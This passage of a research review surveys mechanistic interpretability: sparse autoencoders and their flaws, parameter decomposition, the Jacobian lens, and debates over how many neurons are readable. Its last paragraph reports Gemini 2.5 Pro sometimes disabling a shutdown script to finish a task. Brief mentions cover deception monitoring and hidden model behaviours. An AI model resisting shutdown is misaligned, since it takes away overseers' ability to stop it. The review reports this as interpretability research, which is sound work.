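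Neither result makes SAEs useless. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Others have changed the training objective so that a small set of general latents has to work without the more specific ones. These nested dictionaries reduce the incentive to replace general latents with specific ones, but someone still has to choose the sizes. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. These methods build better dictionaries, but they don't show that any one dictionary is the right one.

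### Readable latents in untrained networks

Researchers often judge SAEs by automatic interpretation. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. The latent scores highly if the description predicts which other passages activate it. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied this method to transformers with random weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the latents still received plausible descriptions, although the networks had learned nothing.

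Even a network with random weights gives different tokens different activation vectors, so an SAE can find a direction for the word "the" or for commas. The description of such a latent is correct, but it describes the text, not anything the network has learned. A good interpretation score is therefore weak evidence that a latent is a unit of the network's computation.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed test on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Most latents no longer reappeared across seeds, although automatic interpretation could still score them highly. Comparing seeds therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones where interpretation scores do not. This counters the objection that SAEs find the same sort of thing in any network, but only for stable latents.

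### Features that disappear into others

A latent can also seem to detect a feature correctly on every example a researcher checks, yet miss the feature in other cases. Chanin and colleagues (2024) call this problem feature absorption and studied it using the first letters of words. An SAE may have a latent that is active for words beginning with L but inactive on "lion", because a more specific "lion" latent is active instead. The "lion" latent's direction contains both the lion feature and the "starts with L" feature, so the SAE can represent both with one active latent instead of two.

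The top examples for the general latent do not show the gap, since they include only words on which the latent is active. Chanin and colleagues found the gaps by training linear probes to recognise first letters and looking for words that the probe identified correctly but that did not activate the latent. They found absorption in hundreds of SAEs, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. This is especially a problem for safety monitoring, where a latent for deception might fail to activate on one kind of deception.

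One can still use such a latent after checking it against a probe. But the probe requires labelled examples of the concept, and much of the appeal of SAEs is that they don't need any.

### The unexplained remainder

SAEs never reconstruct activation vectors perfectly, and the error affects the model's output. One way to measure the damage is to estimate how much training compute would produce a model that performs equally well without an SAE. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites an SAE with 16 million latents for one layer of GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model performed like one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

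In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark examined whether a larger dictionary would capture the rest. They found that a linear function of the original activation vector could predict about half of the reconstruction error, and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. The part that no linear function predicted seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part, so adding latents may not remove it.

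Explained variance, however, is an imperfect measure of what matters to the model. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained each SAE only on what a linear map from an earlier layer could not predict, which stopped the dictionaries for different layers from relearning the same information. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones at every level of sparsity, but the model predicted text better with them when the researchers replaced four layers with reconstructions of the clean activations. At the least sparse setting, the loss with the new SAEs was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. When each reconstruction was instead computed from activations already changed by the earlier ones, ordinary SAEs did better at the sparsest settings and the new ones did better at the least sparse. A small unexplained remainder can therefore matter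 more to the model than a large one, but even the new SAEs left out something the model uses.

### SAEs against simpler tools

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and said it would give SAEs lower priority. The main task was to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A linear probe on the activations did this almost perfectly. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds of request.

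If "harmful intent" is a feature of the model, a complete dictionary should have a latent for it. The model may instead have no such feature, and the probe may have combined many others. In that case, the 20 latents should have been a good basis for the same combination, unless the dictionary lacked some of those features.

Defenders of SAEs can fairly object that the task favours probes, which learn from labelled examples and so have an advantage whenever researchers already know what they are looking for. Neel Nanda, who took part in the DeepMind work, still describes SAEs as useful but "somewhat limited and flawed" in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He thinks they are better for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them.

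### Features that need more than one direction

SAEs assume that each feature has one direction, but some features seem to need at least two. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models place the days of the week around a circle. If Monday is day 0, then day n has the coordinates

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

and adding two days means turning by two sevenths of a circle. The first coordinate alone is about 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't tell them apart. The second coordinate is different for every day, but on its own it puts the days in the wrong order, with Monday (0) between Thursday (0.43) and Friday (−0.43). Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible if it cannot be separated into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. By intervening on the circle, they also showed that models use it to answer questions such as which day comes two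 days after Monday.

An SAE could give each weekday its own readable latent, but a list of the seven would not show that the days form a cycle or how the model adds them. Engels and colleagues found the circle in GPT-2 by looking at a group of SAE latents together, so the dictionary had captured the right region even though no single latent was the right unit. Gerasimov and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because a circle gives no reason to prefer one pair of axes in its plane over another. They cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid SAE descriptions.

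*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) makes the more radical proposal that the natural units are regions of activation space, or groups of neighbouring regions that the network treats alike. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. All the activation vectors that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons form one flat-sided region, called a polytope. Within it, the rest of the network reduces to one matrix and one offset.

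A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) is off for the input 0.5 and outputs 2 for the input 3, even though both inputs lie in the same direction. Lengthening an activation vector can therefore carry it across a boundary where a neuron switches on or off, and so change what the later layers do with it, as happened with some of Hewitt's steering vectors. But a layer with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, far too many to list, so researchers would still need a way to group them. The boundaries are also less clear in models that use smooth functions such as GELU.

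### Taking the weights apart

SAEs describe the vectors that a network computes, but not the weights that compute them. A group now at the company Goodfire developed parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into parts. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the parts should add up to the original weights, any one input should require as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible.

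For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two parts, one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the other with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the first part gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0), so only the first is needed. Only the second is needed for (1, −1). Each part reads one direction and writes one direction, and neither direction is an axis. If the network only receives inputs like these two, the parts are a good description of what the matrix does.

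Braun and colleagues' latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits every weight matrix into such parts and trains a separate network to estimate how important each part is for each token, from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 0 must be removable, and the output should stay the same when any combination of unimportant parts is removed or reduced.

The condition about combinations is needed because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the number unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A method that only removed all the supposedly unused parts together would wrongly treat both as unimportant. VPD instead searches for the combination of removals that most harms the model's output, and trains the parts so that even this combination does little harm.

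The same condition discourages the splitting seen in SAEs. If a method split one mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as important at a time, the others could all switch on at once and distort the output. Braun and colleagues varied the number of parts available to VPD from half to four times the number in their main run, and the number it used barely changed. Transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP layer's output from its input, used more latents when they had larger dictionaries.

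They tested VPD on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD used about 10,000 parts, of which about 205 were necessary for a typical token. Many were easy to interpret. Those in attention layers were usually spread over several heads, which suggests that heads are not the right units either. They also used the parts to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

The decomposition was far from exact. Keeping only the parts with an importance above 0.5 raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 3.02, a level the original had reached after 8% of its training. Longer searches also found more damaging combinations. On a standard measure of the distance between predictions, the output differed from the original by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would not necessarily be desirable, though it isn't obvious how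 much is enough. Another limitation, discussed below the LessWrong post about VPD, is that the method would struggle to separate circuits that are active on every token.

VPD does better than SAEs on dictionary size, and it connects its units to the weights that do the computing. But the evidence comes from a model thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, so it is much too early to say whether VPD would find usable units in a large model.

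### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for directions that make the model more likely to output particular words, rather than directions that rebuild activation vectors. They use a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

A tiny change to a token's residual vector at some layer slightly changes the final layer's vectors for that token and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that converts the first change into the second. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. The model's last step multiplies the final vector by a matrix W to give every token in its vocabulary a score, so the combined matrix WJ has one row per vocabulary token. The row for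 "spider" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output "spider", immediately or later.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough sum of J-lens directions could match almost any vector. The J-space therefore includes only vectors that are sums of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. These directions resemble an SAE dictionary, except that each has a label from the start and none comes from minimising reconstruction error.

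They tested the directions mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider before it can answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

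The researchers also checked whether other directions for the same concepts would have worked as well. For 90 questions, they estimated each hidden concept's direction without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. The J-space component explained only about 10–15% of the variance of these directions. Swapping that component alone changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping everything else did so 28% of the time, or 6% when they also held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed. The small part of a concept's representation inside the J-space thus had most of the effect on the answer.

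Later layers also respond differently to the J-space than to random directions. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, while it amplified the output directions of individual neurons about as much as random ones. The comparison fed each direction to the MLP layer on its own, and the layer may respond differently when other information is present.

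Nanda and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 prompts to estimate J. He considers the results strong evidence that models store intermediate steps in a kind of working memory, but he doesn't consider the J-lens itself canonical. It can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens, and averaging over prompts makes its directions noisy. Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones. A reader of his review tested how well the J-lens detects a model's hidden use of hints. The J-lens scored 0.746 and a baseline that used only the words in the transcript scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

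The J-space also never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and much of the model's ordinary processing does not depend on it. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" and "French" components for a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Only a small fraction of SAE latents had directions aligned with the J-space, and the rest mostly tracked syntax and other low-level information.

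## Studies that read individual neurons

The neurons of an MLP layer would be convenient units if people could read them, because they don't have to be learned or calculated first, as SAE latents and J-lens directions do. The best-known estimates from 2023 suggested that people could read hardly any neurons. By late 2026, one researcher put the figure at about 90%. The models, the tools and the definition of a readable neuron all changed between those estimates.

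### Low scores in 2023

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise properties of a text from only a few neurons at a time. They found clear examples of neurons dedicated to a single property and of properties spread over several polysemantic neurons, but these examples don't show how common each case is.

Bills and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried to score every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's outputs and wrote a description of the neuron, then used only that description to predict the neuron's output on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real outputs. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, which required a correlation above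 0.7. At that correlation, a description accounts for about half the variation in a neuron's output. The test passages for this measure included some that activated the neuron strongly. On randomly chosen passages alone, 0.2% of neurons passed.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the interpretability of neurons and SAE latents from a one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median SAE latent scored 12. The rater saw examples from the whole range of each unit's activity, so a neuron with a clear meaning only at its strongest activations could still score badly. The model was also unusual in having just 512 neurons to handle every kind of text.

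### Neurons with two poles

Most current language models have gated neurons. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual vector, a gate g and a value u, and outputs

a = SiLU(g) · u

where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)). This function is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. If g is 4 and u is 3, the output is about 11.8, and if u is −3, it is about −11.8. If g is −4, the output is only about 0.2 in size either way, so the neuron is nearly off. The neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed direction.

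A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's output. The positive pole adds w to the stream and the negative pole adds −w, and different kinds of text can activate the two. Cammarata counts poles instead of whole neurons. If a neuron's output is positive for French and negative for tax law, he counts two poles, each responding to one kind of text. Bills and colleagues would have had to cover both kinds in one description.

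### Circuits made of neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues tested whether a small set of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could account for the model's subject-verb agreement. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do".

They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct verb's lead over the incorrect one and put the largest contributors in a circuit. They then fixed every other neuron at its average output and measured the lead again. If the correct verb leads by 5 points in the intact model, by 0 when every neuron is fixed, and by 4.5 when only the circuit runs normally, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. To measure completeness, they fixed the circuit and let everything else run normally. If the lead is then 0.5, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

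About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and with about 200 both measures were nearly perfect on new sentences. SAE circuits needed about as many latents. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the residual-stream coordinates of each MLP layer's output rather than the activations of its neurons. Circuits made of those coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. This difference is expected if the nonlinearity makes neurons special, but the comparison isn't a strict rotation test, because W₂ also maps the neurons' outputs into fewer dimensions. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap to SAEs with a better method of estimating contributions.

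The circuits are small partly because the task is narrow. The sentences follow a few templates, and fixing a neuron at its average preserves whatever it contributes to all of them, so the circuit only has to carry the difference between singular and plural. The circuit also has many more connections than neurons. When Arora and colleagues selected connections as well, they needed about 100,000 to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8.

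They also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 neurons with large contributions. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not change the model's top answer, but the other five groups did what their labels suggest. The six groups include only 9% of the neurons the method found.

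One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent role across 50 such questions. Arora and colleagues could scale its output to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata's essay returns to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape they share. If so, it should also respond to other objects with the same V, but not to cats photographed from angles that hide the V.

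Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition in such models. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car detector whose output seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of those neurons for later layers to recover. He now reports that no later layer reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. His report is a good reason to drop the example, but it doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere.

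Cammarata's retraining experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the network and kept the data the same. The original InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. He trained a version of the same size with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also retrained the original architecture, and its deep layers were still messy, so better tools alone cannot explain the difference.

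He trained the improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. Small versions had broad neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. He did not find small networks combining unrelated things to save space, which superposition would predict. But the toy models of Elhage and colleagues also kept features apart when they were common, and dropped any that did not fit. An image classifier may likewise deal mostly with common features, while a language model has to deal with far more rare facts and phrases.

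*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an even older image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the axes along which the activation vectors vary most. This may be because AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, had messier neurons than later designs. The result is compatible with the rotation test of Bau and colleagues, because that test compared neurons with random axes, whereas principal components are fitted to the data.

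### What counts as one job

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for much larger models.

"One main job" allows for what he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron begins with one job and develops others from it during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic, but its history connects the letters to the phrase.

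A chain of associations can connect almost anything, such as cats to jaguars to Jaguar cars, so an explanation made up after seeing a neuron's examples is weak evidence. The order in which a neuron starts responding to different things is better evidence. If the associations are real, it should respond to "diy" before "do it yourself", and should seldom start responding to something unrelated to what it already responds to. Cammarata has watched neurons develop during training and reports that this pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

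Another check would be to mix the passages that activate two unrelated neurons and ask the same judges whether the mixture has one main job. If they often said yes, the 90% would mean little. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers throughout the field should run tests of this sort, comparing each explanation with explicit alternatives, because several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study of a dead salmon in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion.

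The estimate also depends on how weak an activation must be before the judge ignores it. One Qwen neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*. Its weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A judge might count this as one job with related offshoots or as several jobs. Cammarata says that in small samples, about 97% of cases are free of arbitrary mixtures when he considers only strong activations, but he warns against relying on any single score.

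Some of the remaining failures may be faults in the tools. Some of the seemingly unrelated activity in the *Titanic* neuron was a prediction that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier text. Cammarata reports that a closer look at apparently unrelated jobs almost always finds something like this. But if researchers re-examine only the neurons that failed, the estimated share that pass can only rise, even though some neurons that passed may also have unrelated jobs that the tool missed.

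Researchers who agree about the examples can still disagree about how many units are monosemantic, because a unit can pass one test for monosemanticity and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies several tests in current use. A unit may count as monosemantic if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, detects one concept reliably, has a short accurate description, plays one causal role, or cannot be divided into simpler parts.

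Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the residual stream both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, which have little in common, the neuron is polysemantic, but it has a single causal role because its contribution is the same in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron fires, written for an earlier project, does not mention "John".

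*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, defines what a neuron does by its causal roles. For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and group the resulting subcircuits into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

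The number of modes depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as the same mode, and a lenient rule would produce few modes for almost any unit. The paper therefore includes random-direction baselines, which serve the same purpose as a rotation test. The figures in its abstract cover only neurons, so they support the claim that neurons are usable units but do not by themselves show that neurons are better than random directions.

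### Reading neurons by what they add

A neuron adds w or −w to the stream regardless of what activated it, so it can contribute two unrelated concepts at once only if its direction contains both. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to see which words each direction promotes, and found two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron like the "John" one does not count as a failure under this test, however varied its inputs are. The J-lens could miss a second concept that has no single-token name.

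Shone and Dunlap also tested the objection that each layer might use its own code, which would force researchers to translate each neuron before comparing it with neurons in other layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This helps in tracing circuits, because a direction that means "John" in one layer probably means something similar several layers later.

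Facts were spread across more neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore depend on neurons that people can interpret without having a neuron of its own. This fits Linsefors's view that MLP neurons don't need superposition to store facts, but it also means understanding one fact requires looking at many neurons together.

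### How much the weak activations matter

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if the model can do without them. Tigges and colleagues tested whether it can, using a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer is divided into many groups of neurons called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, and a shared expert is active for every token. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero.

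The loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would mean giving the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. Most of these neurons' influence therefore comes from their strongest activations, where their descriptions are also most accurate.

But a small average rise in loss can hide a large effect on a particular ability. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which the gate and the value are both negative. These weak activations seem to matter more for reasoning than the rise in loss would lead us to expect. Removing all the weak activations together could also hide effects that cancel out. Braun and colleagues searched for the most harmful combination of removals because of this problem.

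inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the 17 models without experts, the picture depended on whether one looked at the share of neurons or the number.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
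|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to about 1.3 million. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms but harder to read in full. At one second per neuron, reading the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons in that 21.5% would take about 79 hours for a single token.

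The comparison is slightly unfair to large models. They start with a lower loss, so the allowed 2.9% increase is smaller in absolute terms. It is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. This could explain some of the 20-fold increase, but probably not all of it.

The study also revises the estimate that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs 7.8% of its active neurons, because Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. Once the shared expert's neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together gives the same loss while keeping 12%.

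Routing can make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will appear selective for legal text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet repeated this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

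None of this directly contradicts Cammarata's estimate, because a model could use 286,000 neurons per token and each neuron could still have one clear function. The group behind the replication plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### Detecting a neuron and simulating it

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each one. They then gave a judge model a description and asked whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. Against random text, the judge was right 95% of the time.

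Judges can fairly easily use a neuron's description to tell the passages where it fires from random text. If the neuron fires on passages about Colorado, a judge needs only the general topic to pick them out. Passages about Utah or skiing would be a harder test of whether the description is exact. When a neuron rarely fires, even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about 50 by mistake and one correctly, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. Accuracy may also differ on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this concern in reply to both Goodfire texts.

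A description can correctly identify when a neuron fires without predicting how strongly it fires. Suppose a neuron's outputs for three mentions of Colorado are 1, 2 and 9, and its outputs for three other words are zero. The description "fires on mentions of Colorado" identifies all six cases correctly. But if a simulator predicts the same output for every mention, the correlation with the real outputs is only 0.62. The description would get a perfect score on a detection test but fall below the 0.7 threshold from 2023.

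Tigges and colleagues therefore also tested simulation. They removed a neuron, which raised the loss, and then replaced its strong activations with token-by-token predictions made from its description. The predictions reversed 73% of the restorable increase in loss. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that was restorable, the predictions would reverse about 0.058. This result is much stronger than the one for detection because it shows that a short description preserves most of what the neuron's strong activations do for the model. But the rest of the network stayed intact. If descriptions replaced thousands of neurons, errors in one layer would change the inputs to the next, and the total increase in loss could be much larger than the individual tests suggest.

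In another test, the agents used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are complete, because if a neuron responds to two things, a description of only one could still help someone write text that strongly activates it.

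### Models, tools or definitions

It is tempting to read the rise from 1.7% to 90% as progress on one scale, but the figures answer different questions.

| Work | Model | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Description accounts for half the variation in output | 1.7% of neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Person's rating from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
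| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | One main job, with related offshoots | About 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Description separates activating passages from random text | 95% accuracy |

Each of these results uses a different model and a different standard. Researchers could apply the 2026 methods to GPT-2 XL to find out how much the models changed, and apply the 2023 scoring to Qwen to find out how much depends on the definition.

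The retrained InceptionV1 is good evidence that the architecture made a large difference in image classifiers. Architecture may also have made a difference in language models. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may let a layer hold more features while staying sparse, and that mixtures of experts enforce sparsity by sending each token to only some of the neurons. Neither suggestion has been tested as directly as in the InceptionV1 experiment, which changed the architecture but kept the size and the data the same.

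Better tools have probably helped too. For each Llama neuron, Arora and colleagues used the best of 20 candidate descriptions, chosen by how well a specially trained simulator could predict the neuron's activity from it. Other methods don't rely on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reads first-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small largely from the model's weights. Its method found a neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, and can find such neurons even if they never fire on the short text used for calibration. Some neurons in older models were therefore readable all along, though one example is little evidence about the other 98% that failed in 2023.

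The definition has probably changed a lot as well. Counting poles separately, allowing related offshoots and concentrating on strong activations all make it easier for a neuron to meet. Each choice is defensible, and the sparsity results give some support to the last. But predicting everything a neuron does requires the older, stricter standard, and there is still little evidence that most neurons in current models would meet it.

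### Reactions to the essay

Some readers took the essay to mean more than it claims. The headline of one Chinese news article, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, says that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible, but Cammarata gave that figure only for the last layer of his retrained image classifier. The essay also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

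Other researchers were more sceptical in comments that MIT Technology Review collected and *Media Monitor* relays. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

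Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because labeling each neuron does not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's description was fairer in October than it is now, because the companion paper has since added measurements, but those come from the same company and Cammarata co-wrote the paper.

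There is some independent evidence on whether readable neurons make practical problems easier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything new. The neurons generally recognised harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. In models that were supposed to have forgotten hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, the neurons helped to show that most of the unlearning methods tested had apparently hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

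## The goals proposed for interpretability research

Whether people can reverse-engineer a large model depends partly on what they want to do with the result. For example, a neuron that detects harmful text is useful even if nobody knows how the rest of the model works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish some other practical goal. This definition covers both predicting everything a model will do and using its internals to correct a single unwanted behaviour.

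### Four grades of success

Success in interpretability research could mean at least four things: describing a network's parts, faithfully explaining one behaviour, predicting what the network will do on new inputs, or showing that it contains no harmful mechanism.

Researchers have described parts of models, such as the neuron for Colorado. The test of such a description is whether it predicts the neuron's output on new text. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which the model has to perform as well with the predicted activations as with the real ones. This is similar to the simulation test that Tigges and colleagues ran on single neurons.

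A list of a model's parts can be badly incomplete even when the descriptions of those parts are good. Many SAE latents have convincing descriptions, yet a model performs much worse when an SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that tracing a circuit through several layers takes several SAEs, which may reduce performance even further.

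Arora and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement is one example of a faithful account of a single behaviour. They tested it by holding the neurons outside the circuit at their averages over similar sentences, so the circuit didn't have to supply what those sentences have in common. Gao, who works at OpenAI, prefers to average over the model's whole training text, so that the circuit has to supply this information too.

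Causal scrubbing is a more demanding method. Suppose researchers think a neuron registers only whether a sentence's subject is plural. If they are right, the model should do just as well when they replace the neuron's output on one sentence with a plural subject with its output on any other such sentence. They make all the replacements that their explanation allows at once, and the parts of the model they consider irrelevant can take their values from any sentence.

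An account can pass these tests and still fail on other inputs. A model might add numbers below 100 from memory and larger numbers by some other method, so a perfect account of how it adds 23 + 45 would not explain how it adds 512 + 389. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether this could be true of everything a model does, with a separate explanation for each of many small regions of data and none that covers them all. Researchers could then explain any behaviour they chose to study without becoming better at predicting the next one.

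Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, gives an example of successful prediction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it finished, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They predicted that it would stop resisting if the prompt said that shutdown took priority, and with that prompt the model always complied.

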